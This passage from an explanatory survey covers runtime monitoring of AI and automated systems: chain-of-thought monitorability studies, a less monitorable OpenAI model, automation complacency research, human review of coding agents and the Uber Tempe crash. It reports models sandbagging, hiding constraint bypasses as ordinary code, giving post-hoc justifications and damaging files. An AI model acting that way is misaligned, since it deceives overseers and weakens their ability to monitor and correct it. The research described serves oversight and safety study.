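The monitor was tested on mathematical problems attempted by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. It was also tested on two collections of harmful exchanges with language models. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits. On the mathematical problems, the simple threshold typically raised its alarm about halfway through a wrong solution. A more complex method that tracks evidence over the whole sequence caught more wrong solutions, but much later.

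The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of statistical method. A verifier trained for the task caught nearly all the unsafe sequences in one collection of harmful exchanges, while a general-purpose safety model caught less than 80% in the other. The researchers also tested a signal that takes almost no extra computation, the probability that the generating model gave to its least certain word fragment. With a false alarm limit of about 30% on Mistral's solutions, the separate verifier caught over 90% of wrong solutions, and this probability caught about 50%. At that limit, even the verifier would interrupt a large share of correct solutions.

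The guarantee assumes that the calibration sequences and those seen in deployment come from the same distribution. A new model, a new kind of task or users who try to defeat the monitor can break this assumption. Longer runs can also break it: if engineers calibrate on 20-step tasks and the agent then takes 100 steps, the score has more chances to dip below the threshold. The experiments used mathematical solutions and conversations, which don't involve tools, so they don't establish how well the method works on agents whose actions change their environment.

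### Checking a driving model's path against its reasoning

Some driving models now write out their reasoning. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which takes in camera images and produces a short explanation and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. If the explanation is "change lane left" but the path stays in the lane, the model has made an error, and a monitor can detect the mismatch without knowing the right manoeuvre.

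Checking the path against the explanation is useful only if the explanation is sound. In 150 examples from a simulator built on real drives, annotators judged 50 explanations unreliable, mostly because they relied on something that wasn't in the scene, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path.

A language-model judge scored the match between the written reasoning and the path from 1 to 5, with an alarm at 1 or 2. It did much better when its input included the path's position relative to the lane. In one case the model wrote that it would nudge left, and the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Because the road curved right, the path still ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, and without the lane data the judge raised a false alarm.

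Yu and colleagues then asked whether mismatches reveal danger. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe and 91 were safe:

| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Median time per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual camera images (better version) | 3 | 16 | – |
| Road users within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 | – |
| Fixed rules comparing words and path | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
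| Judge with lane data: Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Judge with lane data: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Judge with lane data: Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | Not timed |
| Judge with lane data: Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |
| Human labels of mismatch | 7 | 19 | – |

Seven of the nine unsafe paths did not match their explanations, and all four judges found all seven. The other two did match, so even a perfect consistency check would have passed them. With only nine unsafe cases, each one changes recall by 11 percentage points. On a second set of 15 unsafe paths, chosen from hazardous scenes, the judges did worse and flagged between 7 and 10.

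Alpamayo makes ten plans a second, which leaves 0.1 seconds for each check. Qwen and DeepSeek took much longer because they wrote out hidden reasoning of their own before answering. DeepSeek generated an average of 691 tokens per check and could examine about one plan in 38. By the time its verdict arrived, a car at 50 km/h would have travelled 52 metres, more than half of the planned path. Qwen's verdict would arrive long after the car had finished the path.

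Jev ran almost ten checks a second because it returns a probability for each possible score and writes no text. It also had the most false alarms of the four judges. Consecutive plans overlap, so a monitor may not have to check every one, but a judge that takes several seconds would still miss a sudden change.

Requiring two alarms in a row raised Qwen's precision at finding mismatches from 58% to 88% but lowered its recall from 88% to 60%. Confirmation rules in pedestrian detection involve the same trade-off.

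These results depend on people first removing the unreliable explanations. The full collection of 150 examples had 17 unsafe paths, and the test left out eight of them, nearly half. A monitor in a car would have to detect unreliable explanations itself. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether acting on the alarms makes driving safer.

### What makes reasoning monitorable

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour from information such as its written reasoning. The reasoning must contain the relevant information, and the monitor must be able to understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores these two requirements as coverage and legibility.

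Monitorability differs from faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model multiplying large numbers may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. The reasoning then leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow it.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found that evidence about a model's internal workings doesn't establish whether its reasoning can be monitored. In a study of security flaws in code, they found internal signals that influenced the model's answers, yet a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common category, even with access to the reference answer. In a study of factual questions, a monitor recognised when a hint from an authority had changed the answer, although seven kinds of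 internal analysis failed to isolate a compact cause.

OpenAI tests monitorability directly. In some tests, researchers add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the model's answer. In others, the monitor identifies the steps the model took or a property of the model's output, such as whether its code cheats on a task. The score, g-mean², is based on the product of the share of positive cases that the monitor recognises and the share of negative cases that it correctly passes. A monitor that recognises 80% of positive cases and passes 90% of negative cases scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

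Monitorability scores can mislead when the monitored behaviour becomes rare. During one training run, monitorability seemed to fall in a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Guan and colleagues at OpenAI traced the fall to noise. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, so many of the "missed" cases were ordinary mistakes. When they applied a stricter filter, the late part of the run had too few real cases to score.

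### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and stated the same day, in its *Safety overview* (2026), that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the monitorability of Astra and Sol at different lengths of reasoning. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths, but the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Much of the decline in monitorability from Sol to Astra came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning is much shorter than Sol's, and the difference in monitorability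 is especially large.

The length of a model's reasoning only partly explains how much it reveals. In one set of health questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In coding tasks that a constraint made impossible, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more explicit about bypassing the constraint.

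Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor had access only to actions and outputs. In some tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged an outside influence more openly than Sol's, but OpenAI attributes other gains to the monitor's mistakes on Sol. When the monitor had access to reasoning and actions, Astra generally scored lower than Sol.

The decline is closely linked to greater ability. Astra can complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI cites UK AI Security Institute tests suggesting that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Users can't currently switch the reasoning off completely, but a model that can work without it depends less on writing down the steps a monitor relies on.

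OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misconduct, compared with 73 of Sol's. If Astra is harder to monitor, missed detections could account for some of the difference. Leaving false alarms aside, they could account for all of it only if the monitor's recall were less than half as high for Astra as for Sol. That seems unlikely for conduct such as deleting data, which is visible in the agent's actions, but more plausible for subtle sabotage. False alarms also matter because so few runs were flagged, and a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the tasks would produce about 540 of them.

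### The price of readable reasoning

The Astra results suggest that one way to make an agent easier to monitor is to have it reason at greater length. Longer reasoning takes more time and computing power, and it gives the monitor more text to process. OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol can't separate the effects of model size and training, so it doesn't establish whether a smaller model that reasons for longer would be a better trade-off.

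Training an agent against a monitor can make the monitor less informative. OpenAI therefore aims to keep strong training pressure off the agent's reasoning, partly by hiding it from automated graders, the models that score an agent's work and so determine what training reinforces. As a result, the graders' scores can't correct a bad plan that appears only in the reasoning.

OpenAI has not always kept to this practice. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders had access to the reasoning in some training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the outside reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. If that is right, hiding the reasoning from graders isn't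 enough to preserve monitorability.

Training that rewards only results may also fail to improve a model's explanations. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Foutter and colleagues of Alpamayo models, in which further training often improved the driving paths while the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

A more efficient design could reduce the amount of written reasoning further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", networks that pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts Fortune interviewed were mainly worried about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher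 who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Without one, a company that gives up efficiency to keep its models readable has competitors that do not have to do the same.

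## Reliable automation against human vigilance

When a runtime monitor pauses an agent or a car hands back control, a person has to decide what happens next. The same person is often the only check on failures the monitor missed. This job gets harder as the system gets more reliable, because a supervisor who rarely sees a failure has little practice at handling one and soon stops paying attention. Much of the supervisor's trust is also justified. If a system makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, failing to check it does no harm in the other 999.

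### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described these problems in process plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers may automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, but they still leave the operator every task they can't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than ordinary operation.

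The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds acts on very little information.

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

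Automation can also hide a developing failure. For example, a controller that compensates for a slow leak may keep the readings steady until it no longer can. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, although engineers usually regard graceful degradation as a virtue.

Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

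### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice automation failures. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

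After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. The constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor, so the result is evidence about the effect of steady reliability more than high reliability.

When system monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. This suggests that when they also had to handle steering and fuel, they could still notice failures but were attending to the other tasks. The sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's claim about longer watches. A phone can compete for a driver's attention in a similar way, as it did for the safety driver in the Tempe crash.

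Making a system less reliable would be a poor way to keep people alert. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer whose failure rate had been raised on purpose. She cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the aid.

### How much of the job the automation does

Researchers use the term "degree of automation" to describe how much of a task a machine takes over. They divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A car that highlights a pedestrian automates the first stage, while one that brakes for the pedestrian automates all four. The degree is higher when automation covers later stages or has more authority within a stage.

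In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main finding of their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They call it the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but makes it worse when the automation fails. The table gives the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and each measure:

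| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The workload result was not statistically significant, and the awareness result was barely significant. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated nonsignificant differences as ties. The correlations therefore measure how consistently performance fell when the automation failed, but not how far, so an average of −0.34 could come from small losses or disastrous ones.

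The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. The correlation in these experiments was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. One plausible reason is that people who still choose the action themselves have to keep track of the situation. But the researchers found this pattern by searching a small subset of the data afterwards, so it needs testing on new data.

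All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such results could predict performance in complex work, because they regard simple and complex systems as different in kind. They then tested the effect with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. According to *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and failure performance did not appear.

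Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The fault was in a plant valve, while the automation, which helped crews through a test procedure, kept working. More help of that kind would be expected to improve the handling of a valve fault. The awareness questions covered which readings were important, not their current values, and eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

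The reply is convincing about the experiment, but it does not resolve Jamieson and Skraaning's original doubt. Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is still open for real workplaces, and it is also open for the public. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) notes that generative AI automates all four stages at once for nearly a billion people, most of whom have not been trained to supervise it.

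Combining a higher and a lower degree of automation can help, as long as they don't fail together. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports a simulated air traffic control experiment in which a lower-degree aid highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict. Participants were worse at catching failures of the higher-degree aid when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they relied on it to direct their attention.

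### What false alarms and misses do to people

Supervisors who get frequent false alarms learn to respond slowly or ignore the alarm, which is known as alarm fatigue. If misses are frequent instead, they learn that silence doesn't mean safety and go back to watching the road or the raw data. This takes attention from their other tasks but also prepares them for the next failure.

Two aids with the same overall reliability can therefore produce different behaviour. Suppose 100 of 1,000 situations contain a hazard, and each aid is right in 950 of them:

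| Aid | False alarms | Misses | Alarms that are real | Silences that hide a hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 45 | 5 | 68% | 0.6% |
| B | 5 | 45 | 92% | 4.8% |

Drivers have good reason to doubt the alarms from aid A and to keep watching when they use aid B. When hazards are rarer, the share of alarms that are real can fall to around 1%, as it did for the pedestrian detector with a 1% false positive rate. A person who has just responded to 99 false alarms is unlikely to stop for the next one, even if stopping at every alarm is still the right policy.

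An automated aid that makes enough errors is worse than no aid. In a 2007 review of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that this happens below a reliability of about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% and adds that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better without it. In a later experiment, reported in Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% and 96% reliable improved people's performance and one that was 60% reliable did not. This result is consistent with a threshold of 70%, but also with almost any other value between 60% and 85%.

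The threshold is of little use for rare hazards because overall reliability, like accuracy, would be close to 100% even for an aid that never raised an alarm. The threshold also depends on how well the person would do without the aid.

### Taking over a car

Adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed, but the driver still has to watch the road. More highly automated cars let the driver do something else. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that, with either kind of system, drivers who turned to other tasks were less aware of the situation than when driving manually. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, still described the findings on partial automation as mixed.

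The time a driver needs to take over is critical. Suppose a car at 100 km/h warns its driver five seconds before it would reach a stationary lorry, which is then 139 metres away. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 48 metres, so the driver has 3.3 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. A driver who needs two seconds stops with 35 metres to spare, but one who needs four seconds hits the lorry at 65 km/h.

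A short average takeover time therefore isn't enough, because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. A fast takeover can also mislead, because a driver may grab the wheel within a second without knowing whether the next lane is free. This is Bainbridge's point about acting on minimal information. If the car gives no warning because it hasn't detected the lorry, the driver's takeover time starts only when she notices the problem herself.

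Cars can monitor the driver's attention, for example with a camera that tracks the eyes, but this adds another detector with its own errors. Suppose the detector checks the driver every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, and the driver is inattentive in 5% of the checks. If it finds 90% of these lapses and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other checks, it gives about 16 correct warnings and 17 false alarms an hour. Warning the driver only after a longer glance away would reduce the false alarms, but the driver would look away for longer before each warning.

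One remote supervisor may watch several robotaxis at once. Suppose each car asks for help once every two hours and each request takes two minutes. A supervisor with ten cars is then busy for ten minutes in every hour, so roughly one request in six has to wait. If better software halves the number of requests, the company can give each supervisor 20 cars without increasing the workload. The supervisor then knows less about each car and is less likely to notice one that is failing without asking for help.

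### Reviewing an agent's work

People who supervise coding agents face the same problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

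Participants readily identified the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. These results support Bainbridge's argument that systems should fail obviously. They also fit a shortcut that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes among experienced developers, who assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

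Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Perhaps one success is enough to undo the warning effect of a visible failure. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants resolved almost the same share of silent defects before the visible failure (39%) as after it (40%).

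Feedback may help more. Halfway through their study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent defects resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the gain. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents did not help.

Neither eye movements nor heart measurements reliably showed whether a participant would resolve a defect. Detecting inattention with an eye-tracking camera is easier in a car, because a driver looking at a phone can't see the road. The camera may still miss a driver who is watching the road but thinking about something else.

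Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. If nearly every request is harmless, it has the same effect as a false alarm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

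Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, so this difference doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

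*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company shouldn't take it as a sign of growing trust. Users can also give fewer approvals without supervising less. Wu and colleagues cite records of millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more.

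Sending people only the doubtful cases would save their attention, if the system can identify them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. One system needed human review of 39.2% of its work to reach 76% reliability, while the other needed review of 29.6%.

However, the reviewer may not add much in those cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI got 76 wrong. One form of AI assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. People who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

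### When better automation raises the total risk

Let λ be the number of failures per 1,000 hours and c the share that the supervisor catches. The number of uncaught failures is

λ × (1 − c).

An upgrade from λ₁ and c₁ to λ₂ and c₂ therefore raises the total risk if

λ₂ × (1 − c₂) > λ₁ × (1 − c₁),

that is, if the share of failures missed grows by a larger factor than the number of failures shrinks. Suppose a system fails 10 times in 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures, which leaves one uncaught. If an upgrade halves the failures, the supervisor has to catch at least 80% of the rest to keep the risk from rising.

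To follow the risk over a series of upgrades, one needs a curve for the supervisor's decline. For illustration, let c = 1 − e^(−λ/a), with a = 4.34 so that c starts at 90%:

| Failures per 1,000 hours | Share caught | Uncaught failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 68% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 37% | 1.26 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.45 |

With this curve, uncaught failures equal λ × e^(−λ/a), which is highest at λ = a. As the system improves from 10 failures per 1,000 hours to 4.34, uncaught failures rise by 60%. They return to their starting level only when the system fails about 1.4 times per 1,000 hours, when it is seven times as reliable as at the start.

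With a different curve, c = λ/(λ + 1.11), the supervisor also starts at 90% and gets steadily worse, but uncaught failures fall with every upgrade, to 0.91 at λ = 5 and 0.71 at λ = 2. So evidence that people catch a smaller share of rarer failures is not enough to show that the total risk has risen. The risk can't rise if the new system has fewer failures in total than the old one had uncaught, which here means cutting failures by a factor of ten. If the supervisor originally caught only half of the failures, halving them is enough.

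Measuring c is difficult for a very reliable system. If the system fails once every 1,000 hours, observing 100 failures takes about 100,000 hours of supervised operation. A simulator can produce failures much faster, but participants who see one every few minutes will be more alert than a driver who hasn't seen one for a year, so the test will probably overestimate c.

In some systems the value of c hardly matters, because failures develop faster than anyone can react. Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary for failures that take only seconds, whatever it cost. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they shouldn't build the system.

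## Conflicts that appeared only in deployment

Failures are rare in a reliable system, which makes human supervision hard to measure and can also hide conflicts inside the system. Suppose a driverless car must stay stopped for a school bus that is letting children off, but must also avoid blocking buses that are waiting to move. In nearly every test scene, both rules lead to the same action, so the results don't show which rule the car would follow if they conflicted. Engineers may find out only when thousands of cars are on the road.

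### Why tests miss them

Hazards may be much rarer in deployment than in testing, which changes the best balance between missed detections and false alarms. They may also look different or occur in new combinations. Ten types of road, five kinds of weather, four levels of light, 20 kinds of road user and ten manoeuvres already make 40,000 combinations, and driving the same route again covers few new ones.

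Errors also cluster across a fleet because all the cars run the same software, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead others. A fallback that is safe for one car can cause trouble when many cars use it at once. Waymo's driverless taxis shut down in San Francisco during a power outage, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Dozens of stopped cars can block a district, a problem that a test with a single car would not reveal.

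Updates can also cause unexpected failures. Suppose a detector gets 950 of 1,000 test scenes right and its replacement gets 960. The replacement may have corrected 30 of the old detector's errors while failing in 20 scenes that the old one got right. Engineers call these new failures regressions, and a broad test can easily miss them. If only five of the 1,000 scenes contain a school bus, and the update cuts the success rate in such scenes from 99% to 90%, the new detector still has a 59% chance of getting all five right.

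An update can also cause a failure without introducing new errors. If a planner has a flaw that matters only when the forecaster predicts that a bus will start moving, an updated forecaster that predicts this more often will expose the flaw, even if its forecasts are better.

### The rule of three

A long record without failures gives less assurance than it seems to. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

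(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the rate were any higher, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound.

For driving, each mile can count as a trial:

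| Miles without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 560,000 | One in 187,000 miles |
| 2 million | One in 667,000 miles |
| 100 million | One in 33 million miles |
| 300 million | One in 100 million miles |

The first row is the route in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber's test cars had already driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents during automated driving, and in none of them did a test car hit a pedestrian. But the loops totaled only about 560,000 miles, and driving that far without such a collision could not rule out a rate of one every 187,000 miles, or one every 17,000 loops.

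The next two rows assume a fleet the size of Waymo's in 2025. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July of that year and were adding about 2 million a week by the autumn. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet stays below one death per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without a death, or almost three years at 2 million miles a week. If one death occurred, it would take about 474 million miles.

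The rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but new software can change it. Waymo released new driverless software in August and November 2025, and miles driven before a release are only indirect evidence of the failure rate after it. The rule also assumes independent trials. If 50 cars with the same software pass the same badly marked road closure on the same night, their passes count as closer to one trial than to 50.

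### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself around the Tempe loop at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with one operator behind the wheel. A woman was walking across the road from the left, pushing a bicycle, at a place without a crosswalk. The street had lighting and the road surface was dry. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Forecast path |
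| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
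| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still over 100 metres away, so an ordinary count of missed objects would not include this case as a failure. The system failed at classifying her and predicting her path.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions, including the two or three consecutive positions that would have shown the woman moving sideways towards the car's lane. Once she kept one class long enough to build up a new history, the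 software predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although it could have predicted such a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered such encounters.

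The software planned to steer around an apparently stationary object 1.5 seconds before the collision. Three-tenths of a second later, the woman was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The software classified this as an emergency, which it defined as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

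Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres, so the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms is well documented in this case. Like a confirmation rule, the delay reduced unneeded braking but made the vehicle react later.

When that second ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. Under another rule, the car used its maximum permitted braking only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Braking that hard could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

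The delay alone probably doesn't explain the death. From the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. If it had started braking then, within its limit on how quickly braking could increase, it would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, 20 m/s³, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h. To stop in time under the original limits, the car would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact, when the software still treated her as travelling along the next lane. These estimates assume that the brakes respond immediately. The repeated loss of her past positions therefore seems more important than the one-second delay.

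The Volvo's own emergency braking might have made up for these errors, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not resolve competing commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations, mostly because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the real car was travelling at about 70 km/h when braking would have started, slightly above the 69 km/h limit that the NTSB gives for the pedestrian function.

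That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down again from six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it described her distraction as a typical effect of the loss of vigilance that automation brings. She had completed the loop 73 times in automated mode. By the rule of three, that many loops without a serious failure can't rule out a failure rate of one in 24, although they may well feel like proof that the car is safe.

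Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. Uber moved to one operator after a tablet made it easier to record events, and said the change let it put more test cars on the road. This is a second documented trade-off, between the amount of testing and the supervision of each car. The NTSB found that the change removed a layer of safety. Uber also rarely checked the video from inside the cars.

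Uber's later changes suggest that some of these conflicts were avoidable. The company changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, so that both companies' systems could run together. It also changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's class changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

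Uber also removed the one-second suppression and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop. At lower speeds the car has more time to check a hazard before it needs to brake hard, so the result doesn't show that the same software could do without the delay at 45 mph.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Uber's car was a prototype, while Waymo's cars carry paying passengers with no one at the wheel. When Waymo recalls its software, it has to describe the defect to NHTSA, so the filings contain the company's own account of what went wrong.

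The clearest documented conflict is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. If the software classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, the car could drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

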